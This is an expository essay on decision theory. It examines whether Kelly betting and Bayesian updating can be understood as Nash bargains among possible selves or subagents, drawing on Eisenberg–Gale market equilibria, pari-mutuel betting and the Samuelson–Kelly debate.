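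Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that when the bargaining is only a metaphor, there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the talks failed, so one has to choose a disagreement point that makes the theory give satisfactory answers. They list three natural disagreement points for bargaining among moral theories. The "anti-utopia" point gives each party the worst payoff it could get from any available option. The random dictator point gives each party its average payoff from a lottery in which one party, drawn according to the weights, decides alone. The third is whatever would happen if the agent did nothing. These three points lead to very different results for the 95-cent bet.

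| Disagreement point | Heads-self, tails-self if talks fail | Stake on heads | Money after heads | Money after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia | $0, $0 | $17.89 | $117.00 | $82.11 |
| Random dictator | $117, $78 | $20.36 | $119.34 | $79.64 |
| Doing nothing | $100, $100 | $0 | $100.00 | $100.00 |

The selves can never agree on a bet if their fallback is doing nothing, though that seems the most natural fallback for a bettor, who can always keep the money. The tails-self loses from any bet on heads, so it would veto one at any odds, and the heads-self would likewise veto any bet on tails. This happens with or without a fee.

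The random dictator point gives the Kelly bet when there is no fee. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if the only options are two pure options and their mixtures, and the disagreement point is anti-utopia, the Nash solution is the random dictator point. At even money, A's pure options are to stake everything on heads or everything on tails, and the theorem gives $120 and $80. With a fee, keeping the cash becomes a third option that no mixture of the other two can match, and the two disagreement points then lead to different bets.

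Kelly betting therefore matches Nash bargaining for all of A's beliefs and all odds only if the disagreement point is zero. For any particular beliefs and odds, any other point on the line from zero to the Kelly outcome would also work, but that line shifts when the beliefs or odds change.

One argument for zero is that no self can have less than nothing. Garrabrant suggests that a zero point should describe an achievable default world, so that everyone can do at least that well at once. But A can also do nothing and leave both selves with $100, so this test doesn't favour zero over $100. Another argument appeals to ownership, since Garrabrant describes the tails-self as the rightful owner of 40% of A's money. That could mean the tails-self has 40% of the bargaining weight, which gives $17.89, or that it keeps its $40 to bet with if bargaining fails, which gives $20.36.

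It is also unclear what counts as having no money. Suppose A has another $10,000 in the bank and bets at even money without a fee. If zero means an empty pocket, A stakes $20. If zero means an empty bank account as well, Kelly's formula gives 20% of $10,100, or $2,020, so A stakes the whole $100 in its pocket. Garrabrant (2022), in *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, discusses a similar case, in which donors reason that their cause will have plenty of money whatever they do and so maximise the ordinary expectation of their own contribution. Garrabrant also admits that the theory is incomplete and asks, "Where do the zero points come from?"

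If we set the disagreement point to zero because that yields the Kelly bet, the bargain can't also be an independent reason to bet that way. Kelly's argument, which concerns long runs of bets, needs no disagreement point. But the bargaining version makes explicit the assumption that the selves are dividing A's whole bankroll and neither has a prior claim to any of it.

### Bayes' rule as a geometric maximisation

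Garrabrant derives Bayes' rule in the same way, by dividing probability among possible worlds instead of money among possible selves. Let P₀ be the agent's old beliefs. Its new beliefs P should maximise

Π_w P(w)^(P₀(w)),

which is the geometric expectation, under the old beliefs, of the probability that the new beliefs give to the true world. With no new evidence, Kelly's lemma gives P = P₀, so the agent doesn't change its mind. An ordinary expectation would tell it to put all its probability on whichever world it already thought likeliest.

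Suppose the agent learns that the true world lies in some set X. The new beliefs must give every world outside X a probability of zero. But the product includes each of those probabilities raised to a positive power, so it is zero for every candidate P, and maximising it can't determine the new beliefs.

Garrabrant's remedy is to require only that P(X) be at least b, for some b just below one, and then let b approach one. Once b exceeds the old probability of X, the lemma applies separately inside and outside the set:

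P(w) = b P₀(w)/P₀(X) for worlds in X,

P(w) = (1 − b) P₀(w)/(1 − P₀(X)) for the others.

As b approaches one, the probability of each world w in X approaches P₀(w)/P₀(X), which is Bayes' rule, and the probability of each world outside X approaches zero. In the coin example, a world consists of a hypothesis (A's or B's) and a result. The table shows the update when the agent starts with equal confidence in A and B and then learns that the coin landed heads.

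| Required probability of heads | A and heads | B and heads | A and tails | B and tails | Geometric expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old beliefs) | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.450 | 0.304 |
| 0.9 | 0.771 | 0.129 | 0.031 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 0.849 | 0.141 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| Limit at 1 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio between the two heads worlds is 6 to 1 in every row, and the last row gives the familiar 6/7 and 1/7. The Bayesian beliefs are the limit of a sequence of best choices, but at the limit itself every choice scores zero, including the Bayesian beliefs.

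The rows for 0.9 and 0.99 follow Jeffrey's rule, which is for evidence that changes the probability of an event without making it certain. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) notes that Jeffrey's rule also follows from minimising Σ P ln(P/P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs P from the old beliefs P₀. Garrabrant's rule amounts to minimising Σ P₀ ln(P₀/P), the same divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped.

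The more common version needs no limit to handle excluded worlds. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) explains that x ln x approaches zero as x does, so a world with zero probability under the new beliefs adds nothing to the sum. The divergence becomes infinite only if a world has positive probability under the new beliefs but had zero under the old ones. One can therefore set P(X) to one at the start, and minimizing the divergence gives Bayes' rule.

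The two versions give different results for other kinds of evidence. Say an agent thinks the faces 1, 2 and 3 of a three-sided die are equally likely, then learns that the average roll is 2.5. Garrabrant's rule gives the faces probabilities of about 0.14, 0.23 and 0.64, while the more common rule gives 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62. Both rules reduce to Bayes' rule when the evidence only excludes some worlds, so deriving Bayes' rule doesn't show that the geometric expectation is the right thing to maximise.

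The introduction to Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022) lists Bayesian updating as "(arguably)" one of the techniques that maximise a geometric expectation. Garrabrant calls deriving updates this way needlessly complicated for ordinary evidence, but hopes to use it for stranger kinds, such as learning that two events are independent. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.5 to both X and Y happening, 0.1 to X alone, 0.1 to Y alone, and 0.3 to neither. If it learns that X and Y are independent, the maximisation keeps the probability of each at 0.6 and lowers the probability of both from 0.5 to 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). But *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* argues that any extension of Bayes' rule needs both new evidence and a judgement that the old conditional probabilities still apply. Garrabrant's rule builds in a judgement of that kind by using the old beliefs as weights.

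It is also hard to see this update as a bargain. A Nash bargain gives every party with positive weight more than its disagreement payoff whenever it can do so for all of them at once, but a world that the evidence excludes has positive weight and receives nothing. The evidence removes some parties, and the bargain only determines how the rest divide the removed parties' share.

### Can possible selves bargain at all?

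Even the two selves in the betting case may not be proper parties to a bargain. Real negotiators can refuse an offer and do things for each other. The tails-self can't refuse the bet, because it doesn't exist when A places it, and it can't do anything for the heads-self, because the two will never meet.

Thoma (2016), in *Negotiating with Myself*, raises a similar objection about selves at different times. Suppose you will attend a conference in a beautiful city only if you can trust yourself to work in the evenings. Your earlier self might offer your later self the trip in exchange for self-control. Thoma replies that the later self never agreed to this, because it wasn't there to be consulted. It owes the earlier self no more than a farmer owes a neighbour who harvested his field, unasked, while he napped. If we say instead that the two selves are one person, that person has changed their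 mind about self-control, and people may normally revise their plans when they change their minds.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to A. The traveller's later self can break the deal by going to the beach, but once A has handed over the stake, neither possible self has a promise to keep. The missing consent is still a problem. If we say that the heads-self and the tails-self are both A, then A is one person choosing how much risk to take rather than two selves striking a bargain.

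Garrabrant defends the bargain as fair from behind what philosophers call the veil of ignorance, where you don't know which person you are. The argument doesn't depend on consent. Behind the veil, a utilitarian maximises the average utility of the people they might be, and an egalitarian maximises the utility of whoever is worst off. Both need exchange rates between different people's utilities, which Garrabrant argues can't be determined from preferences alone. But Garrabrant proves that if we know the probability of being each person and have a zero point for each person's utility, there are exchange rates at which the utilitarian and the egalitarian can choose the same option, and that this option is the Nash solution.

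As in the proof for Nash's axioms, we choose units of utility so that everyone gets 1 at the Nash solution. If an option had an average utility above 1, mixing in a little of it would raise the Nash product. But the Nash product is already as large as possible, so no option's average can exceed 1, and nobody can get more than 1 unless somebody else gets less.

With the 95-cent bet, this means measuring the heads-self's money in units of $117 and the tails-self's in units of $82.11. The weighted average is then 1 whatever the size of the bet on heads, so the utilitarian is indifferent between stakes. The egalitarian picks $17.89, the only stake that gives both selves a full unit.

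A's ignorance is more literal than in the usual thought experiment, because before the flip A doesn't know which self it will be. Its beliefs about the coin also give the probability of being each self, which is much harder to find when the parties are different people. In a comment on Garrabrant's essay, Charlie Steiner objects that the veil of ignorance only seems neutral, because deciding who counts as a person and what they want requires modelling assumptions. With a coin, there is little dispute about who the selves are and what they want, but the problem can arise for bettors too, as it does with the merged selves in the horse race.

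The fairness argument assumes the zero point, so it can't explain why the disagreement point should be no money instead of the $100 that A already has. It is also somewhat weaker when the parties are versions of one bettor. Nash bargaining is attractive between strangers largely because there is no agreed way to compare their utilities. But A's two selves have the same tastes and count their money in the same dollars. If a dollar is worth the same to both, the utilitarian behind the veil doesn't need special units and stakes all $100 on heads.

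Garrabrant allows for this, and writes that one might want the Nash solution for fairness even if utilities were comparable. Garrabrant also thinks there is good reason to Kelly bet when there is only one round. For that single bet, the argument will persuade people who think A would wrong its tails-self by leaving it with nothing. Someone who maximises expected money can accept all the mathematics and still reply that A took a good gamble and lost.

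## When is a market among subagents also a Nash bargain among them?

Subagents in a market trade with each other, so it's easier to see them as negotiating than the two possible selves of a single bettor, who never meet. A gives B tails claims in return for heads claims, so each gives up what the other values more. In 1959 Eisenberg and Gale proved that a market of this kind can reach the same outcome as a weighted Nash bargain among the traders. Their theorem came from a study of horse racing, and the bettors in it aren't Kelly bettors.

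### Betting against the pool

In pari-mutuel betting, the system used at racetracks, the bettors set the odds themselves. Freeman and Pennock, in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, trace it to the Spanish entrepreneur Joseph Oller in 1867. The track pools all the stakes and divides them among the people who backed the winner, in proportion to their stakes. If a fraction π(s) of the pool is on horse s, then, ignoring the track's cut, a dollar on that horse returns 1/π(s) dollars when it wins. A dollar spent on state claims at a price of π(s) would return the same, so the pool is a market in state claims with these fractions as prices.

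*Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (Brown and Lin, 2012) restates Eisenberg and Gale's model. Bettor i gives horse s a probability p_i(s) and has a budget w_i, and the budgets sum to one. To maximize expected payoff, each bettor backs only the horses with the highest p_i(s)/π(s), where π(s) is the share of all the money that is bet on s. The problem is circular because bettors need the odds to choose their bets, and those bets determine the odds. Eisenberg and Gale proved that there is always exactly one set of odds at which nobody wants to move any money.

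They found it by turning the problem into a maximisation. Suppose there is one claim on each horse to go round. Let x_i(s) be the amount of it that bettor i holds, and let u_i = Σ_s p_i(s) x_i(s) be bettor i's expected payoff. An allocation is a competitive equilibrium exactly when it maximises

Σ_i w_i ln u_i, subject to Σ_i x_i(s) ≤ 1 for every s.

The sum Σ_i w_i log u_i is the logarithm of the weighted Nash product, Π_i u_i^(w_i). The budgets w_i are the bargaining weights, and every subagent gets nothing at the disagreement point.

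Patz and Picur (1975), in *Obtaining Consensus Probability Distributions and the Pari-Mutual Method*, work through a race with three equally rich bettors.

| | Bettor 1's belief | Bettor 2's belief | Bettor 3's belief | Average belief | Equilibrium price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Horse 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.33 |
| Horse 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

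Bettor 1 thinks horses 1 and 2 are equally likely to win and bets all its money on horse 2 because claims on it are cheaper. Bettor 2 bets everything on horse 1, and bettor 3 splits its money evenly between horses 1 and 3. Their expected payoffs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and no other division of the claims would make the product of these payoffs larger.

### The prices are Lagrange multipliers

Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria (2021), in *Matching Markets*, prove the theorem with a few lines of calculus. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier π(s), which is the rate at which the objective would rise if there were slightly more than one claim on s. Giving subagent i a little more of that claim raises the objective at the rate w_i p_i(s)/u_i. At the maximum this rate can't exceed π(s) for anybody, and it must equal π(s) for everybody who holds some of the claim. Rearranging gives

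p_i(s)/π(s) ≤ u_i/w_i, with equality if x_i(s) > 0.

If π(s) is the price of a claim on s, the left-hand side is the expected payoff that subagent i gets for each unit of money it spends on s. Each subagent therefore holds only the claims that it considers the best value. For those claims π(s)x_i(s) = w_i p_i(s)x_i(s)/u_i. Adding this up over the states, and remembering that Σ_s p_i(s)x_i(s) is u_i, gives

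Σ_s π(s) x_i(s) = w_i.

So each subagent spends exactly its budget. If every state gets a positive probability from at least one subagent, every multiplier is positive and no claim is left over. These are the conditions for a competitive equilibrium, and the same steps in reverse show that every equilibrium maximises the product. The budgets enter the maximisation only as bargaining weights, not as constraints, and the spending limits follow from the solution.

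Budgets are natural weights for another reason. Suppose B split into two subagents with B's beliefs and half of B's money each. Together they would buy what B bought, so a bargain that matches the market must also have the same outcome with or without the split. Xu and colleagues use this condition to motivate the weighted product. In *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, Vazirani (2009) credits Ehud Kalai with a counterpart in bargaining theory, that giving one party a weight of three has the same effect as including three copies of that party in the bargain.

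A market can reach the Nash bargain without anyone solving the maximisation. Cole, Devanur and colleagues (2016), in *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare*, derive a companion problem of minimising a function of the prices whose slope is the excess supply of each good. An auctioneer who raises the prices of scarce goods and lowers the prices of those left over therefore moves downhill on this function towards the bargain. Brown and Lin's model has no auctioneer. Bettors drawn at random from a large population arrive one at a time, and each stakes a dollar on the horse with the best expected return at the current odds. Brown and Lin prove that the odds converge to Eisenberg and Gale's with probability one.

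### What risk-neutral subagents agree to

When A and B trade in this market, A spends everything on heads claims and B spends everything on tails claims at any price of heads between 0.1 and 0.6. Half the money is on each side, so the price is 0.5. A gets the whole heads claim, which it values at 0.6, and B gets the whole tails claim, which it values at 0.9. The product of their expected payoffs is 0.54, the largest possible. Because their weights are equal, this allocation also maximizes the weighted product. After the coin lands, one of them has all the money.

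Kelly bettors instead reach a price of 0.35, and after heads they hold 6/7 and 1/7 of the money, as Bayes' rule requires. The table compares the two outcomes with a third in which A and B each keep half of every claim and don't trade.

| | Price of heads | Expected payoffs (A, B) | Product | Geometric expectations (A, B) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | – | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 |
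| Risk-neutral bettors | 0.50 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.54 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Kelly bettors | 0.35 | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.57, 0.59 | 0.34 |

If the subagents bargain over expected payoffs, the Kelly outcome is poor, because another division gives a Nash product about a third larger. A Kelly market is therefore not the Nash bargain that Eisenberg and Gale described. Using their theorem to show that Kelly betting is bargaining requires specifying what the parties are bargaining over.

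The two markets also treat beliefs differently. The risk-neutral price depends only on how much money is on each side. If B raised its probability of heads from 0.1 to 0.49, the price would stay at 0.5, while the Kelly price would rise from 0.35 to about 0.55. And if A owned 70% of the money, the risk-neutral price would equal A's belief, 0.6, as long as B's probability was lower. Freeman and Pennock note that Eisenberg and Gale themselves discussed this defect, that some bettors' beliefs sometimes have no effect on the odds.

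Because of this, risk-neutral odds can be biased even if the bettors are right on average. Brown and Lin prove that when beliefs about two horses follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to spread probabilities over a population, the equilibrium price of the favourite is always below the bettors' average probability that it will win. If their probabilities for the favourite have a density of 2p between 0 and 1, for example, the average is 0.67 but the price is 0.62. Equally rich Kelly bettors would set the price at the average. Brown and Lin offer this bias as part of the reason people in real races bet too little on favourites and too much on longshots.

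Both market models assume that the subagents act on their real beliefs. Freeman and Pennock consider bettors who each report a probability to a proxy that bets for them, and show that a bettor can gain by lying. If A reported 0.11, the price would fall to 0.11, so A could buy cheaply from B and keep most of its cash. A's expected payoff, calculated from its real beliefs, would rise from 0.60 to 0.78. Freeman and Pennock prove that the incentive to lie shrinks as the number of bettors grows, but an agent may have only a few subagents.

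### Moving the logarithm inside the expectation

The Kelly market does maximise a product, and the difference from Eisenberg and Gale's lies in where the logarithm goes. Risk-neutral bettors jointly maximise

Σ_i w_i ln [Σ_s p_i(s) x_i(s)],

and Kelly bettors jointly maximise

Σ_i w_i Σ_s p_i(s) ln x_i(s).

The first expression takes the logarithm of each subagent's expected payoff, and the second takes the expectation of the logarithm. The second is never larger, and it equals the first only if each subagent has the same wealth in every state it thinks possible.

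In the second expression each state is a separate problem. For state s one has to divide a single unit of money so as to maximise Σ_i w_i p_i(s) ln x_i(s). Kelly's lemma gives shares proportional to w_i p_i(s), so

x_i(s) = w_i p_i(s)/q(s), where q(s) = Σ_j w_j p_j(s).

The Lagrange multiplier for state s is w_i p_i(s)/x_i(s), which equals q(s), the price in the Kelly market. Therefore x_i(s) = w_i p_i(s)/q(s), which is what a Kelly bettor with wealth w_i holds when claims cost q(s), the Bayesian posterior of hypothesis i after s occurs, and the solution to a weighted Nash bargain.

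Each party to that bargain is a pair of a subagent and a state. The example has four: A-if-heads with a weight of 0.30, B-if-heads with 0.05, A-if-tails with 0.20 and B-if-tails with 0.45. Each values money linearly and gets nothing if there is no agreement. The two heads parties divide one unit of money 6 to 1, as two people with that ratio of bargaining power would.

These weights are the probabilities that Marge would assign, even though each uses a different subagent's opinion of the coin. She thinks A and B equally likely to be right, so for her the probability that A is right and the coin lands heads is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. The bargain reproduces Bayes' rule because its weights are a Bayesian's joint probabilities for hypotheses and outcomes. If every party's weight instead used one shared probability of heads, say 0.35, the two heads parties would have equal weights and would split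 the money equally. The subagents would then not bet, and the agent would learn nothing from a head about which of them to trust.

We can also keep only two parties, A and B, and let each value its holdings by their geometric expectation, G_i = Π_s x_i(s)^(p_i(s)). The objective becomes Σ_i w_i ln G_i, the logarithm of a weighted Nash product of the G_i. Each G_i is a Cobb–Douglas utility. It is homogeneous of degree one, so doubling all of a subagent's holdings doubles it. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2024) recounts that Eisenberg extended the original theorem in 1961 to every concave utility with this property. The Kelly market is therefore a case of the extended theorem, with geometric expectations in place of expected payoffs.

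The same bargain applies when the subagents bet with outsiders. Suppose a house sells claims at prices r(s) that add up to one, and A and B have W dollars between them. They can now move money from one state to another, so the only constraint is that their claims cost W in total. By Kelly's lemma, subagent i gets W w_i p_i(s)/r(s) in state s. A and B each ended with this same amount in Garrabrant's example, where they bet separately against the house.

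Betting matches bargaining for a wider range of utilities than it matches updating. Xu and colleagues list a family of utilities of the form [Σ_s p_i(s) x_i(s)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ is at most one. A risk-neutral bettor has ρ = 1, the limit as ρ approaches zero gives a Kelly bettor, and a negative ρ describes someone more cautious than a Kelly bettor. All of these utilities double when the holdings double, so in every case the market equilibrium is a Nash bargain. But if A and B both had ρ = 1/2, the price of heads would be about 0.40, and A would own about 98% of the money after heads, rather than the 86% given by Bayes' rule.

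### Is a geometric expectation a utility?

In Nash's theory, a party values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of its utilities for the prizes, and the proof uses lotteries to fill in the set of feasible outcomes. A Kelly bettor values a lottery, like any other gamble, at its geometric expectation. Suppose a lottery gives A either one unit of money or a quarter of a unit, with equal chances. A values it at √(1 × 0.25), or 0.5, and so would rather have 0.6 for certain, even though the average prize is 0.625. Calling G_A a utility in Nash's sense therefore means assuming that A is cautious about the coin but indifferent to risk when a lottery decides how the claims are divided.

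The four-party version formally avoids the problem because each party values money linearly. But it then faces the difficulty Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise, that such parties don't mind drawing lots for everything.

The result changes slightly if the bargain uses a Kelly bettor's actual utility, the expected logarithm of its wealth. The disagreement point can't be zero wealth, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so we use what A and B started with, half of the money each in either state. Each subagent's gain is then its expected growth rate, and the Nash solution maximises the product of the two rates. This gives a price of about 0.356 instead of 0.35, and A ends up with 86.2% of the money after heads instead of 85.7%. A's expected growth rate at the Kelly outcome is lower than B's (0.13 against 0.17), and the Nash solution makes up for this by dividing the money as if A had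 started with 51% of it. The identity with Bayes' rule therefore depends on choosing G_i as the utility and zero as the disagreement point, as well as on Nash's axioms.

A sceptic can also describe the Kelly market without mentioning bargaining. If the utility of money is its logarithm, the objective Σ_i w_i Σ_s p_i(s) ln x_i(s) is a weighted sum of utilities. A utilitarian planner who gave A and B equal weight would divide the claims in the same way. Since both descriptions lead to the same allocation, the allocation is not evidence for one over the other.

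The planner, the Nash bargain and the market require different assumptions about the weights. The planner must first decide that a unit of log wealth counts equally for A and B, because doubling A's utility would double A's influence. Maximizing the Nash product of the G_i gives the same result if G_A is measured in other units, but not if G_A is squared. Squaring G_A doubles its logarithm, which has the same effect as doubling A's utility in the planner's case. Neither change affects the market, because A would still rank its options in the same order and buy the same claims. Budgets determine how much each subagent counts in the market, and the Nash product agrees with them only when each utility is written so that it doubles when the subagent's holdings double.

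### Utilities that don't scale

That condition fails easily. Suppose B is still risk-neutral, but its utility is now the square root of its expected payoff. B makes the same purchases as before, so it still gets every tails claim in the market. The square root, however, halves B's effective weight in the Nash product, so A now gets one sixth of the tails claims in the bargain. Doubling B's weight restores the match here, but for many utilities no correction fixed in advance will.

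Suppose two subagents with equal budgets divide six free hours. One wants to play, and its utility equals its hours, h. The other wants to sleep, and its utility is ln(1 + h), so doubling its hours less than doubles its utility. Hours are the only good, so each subagent buys three in the market. The Nash bargain instead gives play 3.8 hours and sleep 2.2.

Garg and colleagues explain the gap by comparing two kinds of demand. A buyer in a market chooses the best bundle x that costs no more than its budget w_i. At the Nash bargain, each party holds the bundle that maximises

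w_i ln u_i(x) − (cost of x),

with the multipliers as prices. Imagine enlarging that bundle by 1%. If u_i is homogeneous of degree one, the first term rises by about 1% of w_i and the second by 1% of the cost. At the maximum these must cancel, so the bundle costs exactly w_i, and the buyer in the market would choose it too. With ln(1 + h) the first term rises more slowly, and the sleep subagent stops after spending only 59% of its budget. In a market it would go on buying, because unspent money is worth nothing to it.

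For concave utilities, the gap between the two solutions is limited. Garg and colleagues prove that any competitive equilibrium reaches at least (1/e)^(1/e), or about 69%, of the largest possible Nash product (with the weights adding up to one), and that no higher bound holds in general. In the example, the market reaches 97%. The Nash bargain always gives each party at least half of the utility that its budget could have bought at the bargain's own prices, and in the example the sleep subagent gets 75%. A stronger guarantee holds for a class of utilities that includes every sum of separate concave terms, one for each good. In that class, the bargain gives each party at least half of the utility it would get at any market equilibrium.

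When the market and the Nash bargain give different outcomes, the market has the advantage that, with equal budgets, no buyer prefers another's bundle to their own. Under the Nash bargain, the sleep subagent would rather have the other's 3.8 hours than its own 2.2. But a market can have several equilibria in which the same buyer fares very differently, and finding one can be computationally hard. The Nash bargain determines a single level of utility for each party, and standard convex optimisation methods can find it.

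This also requires goods that the subagents can divide and hold privately, which rules out a single action they all have to share. Even a private good is a problem if it can't be divided. Xu and colleagues point out that if two buyers with equal budgets want the same indivisible item, no price clears the market, because both want it at any price they can afford and neither can buy it at a higher price. The Nash product is zero whoever gets the item, so maximizing it doesn't determine who should get it.

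### Bargaining from what each subagent owns

The theorem also needs a disagreement point of zero, and subagents who already own something could refuse to trade and keep it. Vazirani (2010), in *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game*, studies this case with linear utilities. Each party arrives with an endowment of goods worth c_i to it, and the bargain maximises the product of the gains u_i − c_i. With weights, the condition on the multipliers becomes

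π(s) = w_i p_i(s)/(u_i − c_i) for every claim that i holds,

and adding up as before shows that party i spends w_i u_i/(u_i − c_i). Its spending is no longer fixed in advance. The smaller its gain compared with what it started with, the more it gets to spend. Vazirani calls the corresponding market a flexible budget market.

Let A and B be risk-neutral again, and let each own half of both claims, so that c_A and c_B are 0.5. Their endowments are then worth the same at any prices, and trade leads to the earlier outcome in which A takes heads and B takes tails. A gains 0.1 and B gains 0.4. A Nash bargain that starts from the endowments also gives A about 10% of the tails claims, which raises A's gain to 0.14 and lowers B's to 0.31. The price of heads is now 60% of the combined price of the two claims, and at these prices A's bundle is worth 64% of the total. Ordinary trade could not give A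 this bundle, because A's endowment is worth only half of the total.

Vazirani describes how engineers switched from one kind of bargain to the other. A wireless router must divide its time among users whose connections are good in different conditions. Many 3G base stations did this by maximising Σ_i ln u_i, with a method that Qualcomm built into its chips. Some users sometimes got unacceptably little, so the engineers let each user set a minimum c_i and maximised Σ_i ln(u_i − c_i) instead. The method then became unstable, because its intermediate estimates could make u_i − c_i tiny or negative.

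A bargain from endowments may also have no solution. Suppose A and B agree that the coin lands heads 35% of the time. They then value all the claims together at 1, so no allocation can give both subagents more than the 0.5 they already have. The product of gains is never above zero, so its logarithm is undefined and there are no multipliers to serve as prices. Vazirani's algorithm therefore begins by testing whether any allocation would leave every party strictly better off. Végh (2018) solves the weighted version of the game in *Concave Generalized Flows with Applications to Market Equilibria* and contrasts it with the market of fixed budgets and linear utilities, where equilibrium prices always exist. In that market, the price of heads would be 0.35 and neither A nor B would have any reason to trade.

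## Why would a subagent bet to maximise the logarithm of its wealth?

Wealth in a market follows Bayes' rule only if the subagents are Kelly bettors, and so far we have only assumed that they are. People who recommend Kelly betting give several reasons for it, which depend on quite different facts about the subagent and its situation.

### Long-run growth

The standard reason is that Kelly bettors end up richer. Suppose subagent A is right that heads has a probability of 0.6, and it bets at even money on one flip after another, staking a fraction f of its current wealth each time. The logarithm of its wealth is then a sum of independent terms, each with the mean

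g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, A's average growth per flip approaches g(f), which is largest at the Kelly stake of 20%. The table is for a bettor who starts with 100 units.

| Stake per flip | Growth rate g | Wealth after 100 flips, 60 of them heads | Expected wealth after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 450 | 724 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 749 | 5,050 |
| 50% | −0.034 | 3.3 | 1.4 million |
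| 100% | −∞ | 0 | 8.3 billion |

The 8.3 billion comes entirely from the chance of 100 heads in a row, which is less than 1 in 10²², and in every other case the bettor ends with nothing.

Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the result to rivals who vary their stakes in any way they like. The reasoning is simplest with state claims. A spends a fraction p(s) of its wealth on claims on state s, and a rival spends b(s). If s occurs, the price cancels, and the rival's wealth relative to A's changes by the factor b(s)/p(s). The expected value of this factor is

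Σ_s p(s) × b(s)/p(s) = Σ_s b(s) = 1.

So if the two start equally rich, the expected ratio of the rival's wealth to A's stays at one however long they play, and at any given time the rival has at most a one in ten chance of being ten times as rich as A. The expected logarithm of the factor is negative unless b and p are the same, so the typical ratio falls. Breiman proved that with probability one the ratio settles at a finite limit, which is zero if the rival's shortfalls in expected log growth add up to infinity. A rival who staked 21% on every flip would therefore fall infinitely far behind A, while one who staked half its wealth for a hundred flips and then copied A would not.

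*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* argues that the long run can be quite long when bets are risky. After 100 flips, A has only about a 70% chance of being ahead of somebody who stakes 10%. The chance rises to 94% after 1,000 flips and takes about 2,100 to reach 99%. Kelly betting can also be the wrong policy when there is a deadline. If A has 100 units and needs 200 after a single flip, staking everything succeeds 60% of the time, while the Kelly stake is too small to reach 200 even if A wins.

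The theorem also assumes that the Kelly bettor knows the true probabilities. A and B could each use it to argue that they will outgrow the other, and at most one of them would be right. If A's probabilities are the true ones, B's stake of 80% on tails typically costs it about half its wealth per flip, and B would do far better not to bet.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that even a very long series of favourable bets gives most people no reason to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (reprinted in 2011), he attacked the belief that maximising it at every stage maximises, at least approximately, the expected utility of final wealth. He accepted the growth theorem, and in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (also reprinted in 2011), an essay in words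 of one syllable, he grants that the log maximiser will beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars".

*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes three investors from Samuelson's letters. Tom's utility is √w, Dick's is ln w and Harriet's is −1/w. With A's beliefs and even money, Tom stakes 38% of his wealth, Dick stakes the Kelly 20% and Harriet stakes 10%. These stakes don't depend on how many flips remain. Harriet, for instance, minimises the expected value of 1/w. Over independent flips, this is a product with one factor per flip, so she minimises each factor separately.

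If Harriet copies Dick, the factor is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8, which is exactly 1, so by her own standards betting like Dick is no better than not betting. She values her own stake as much as a certain gain of about 1% per flip. Starting with 100 units and betting on 100 flips, she values her own policy as much as a certain 276 units and Dick's as much as a certain 100. The gap widens with more flips, even though Dick becomes ever more likely to finish richer than her. This is because Harriet gives great weight to the unlikely sequences in which Dick loses nearly everything.

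Such sequences do occur in simulations. Ziemba reports 1,000 runs of 700 bets, each bet with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Kelly bettors who started with $1,000 finished with a median of $17,269, and 166 of them had more than $100,000. But 130 made no profit, and the unluckiest finished with $18. Bettors who staked half as much finished with a median of $8,043, but only 46 of them made no profit.

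Ziemba accepts Samuelson's mathematics, but replies that Kelly bettors don't need to claim their policy is best for every utility function, since no policy is. He also cites Harry Markowitz, who observed that the answer depends on what stays fixed as the series of bets gets longer. Samuelson is right if the investor's utility for final wealth stays fixed, but maximising the expected logarithm is best in the limit if the fixed utility is for the growth rate achieved. David Luenberger, whom Ziemba also cites, considered investors who care only about the distant future, so that changing their wealth at any finite number of dates makes no difference to them. Such investors look only at the average of log wealth, or trade it off against the variance. People who need to spend money sooner don't have these preferences.

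Online debates about Kelly betting have reached much the same conclusion. SimonM's *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that Kelly betting is about repeated bets and has its long-run properties whatever the bettor's utility. That is true, but those properties are a reason to bet Kelly only if the bettor cares about them, and a comment on the essay points out that someone who maximises expected money won't. Baker's *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?* finds that a bettor with linear utility should stake the maximum in every round of any finite game. Working backwards shows why. On the last flip A does best to stake everything, so each unit it holds beforehand is worth 1.2 units in expectation. Its utility is therefore still linear one flip earlier, so it should stake everything then too, and likewise on every flip before that.

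*A non-logarithmic argument for Kelly* uses an endless game to defend Kelly betting even for someone with linear utility. Such a game has no last flip from which to reason backwards, and a bettor who stakes everything on each flip is certain to go broke.

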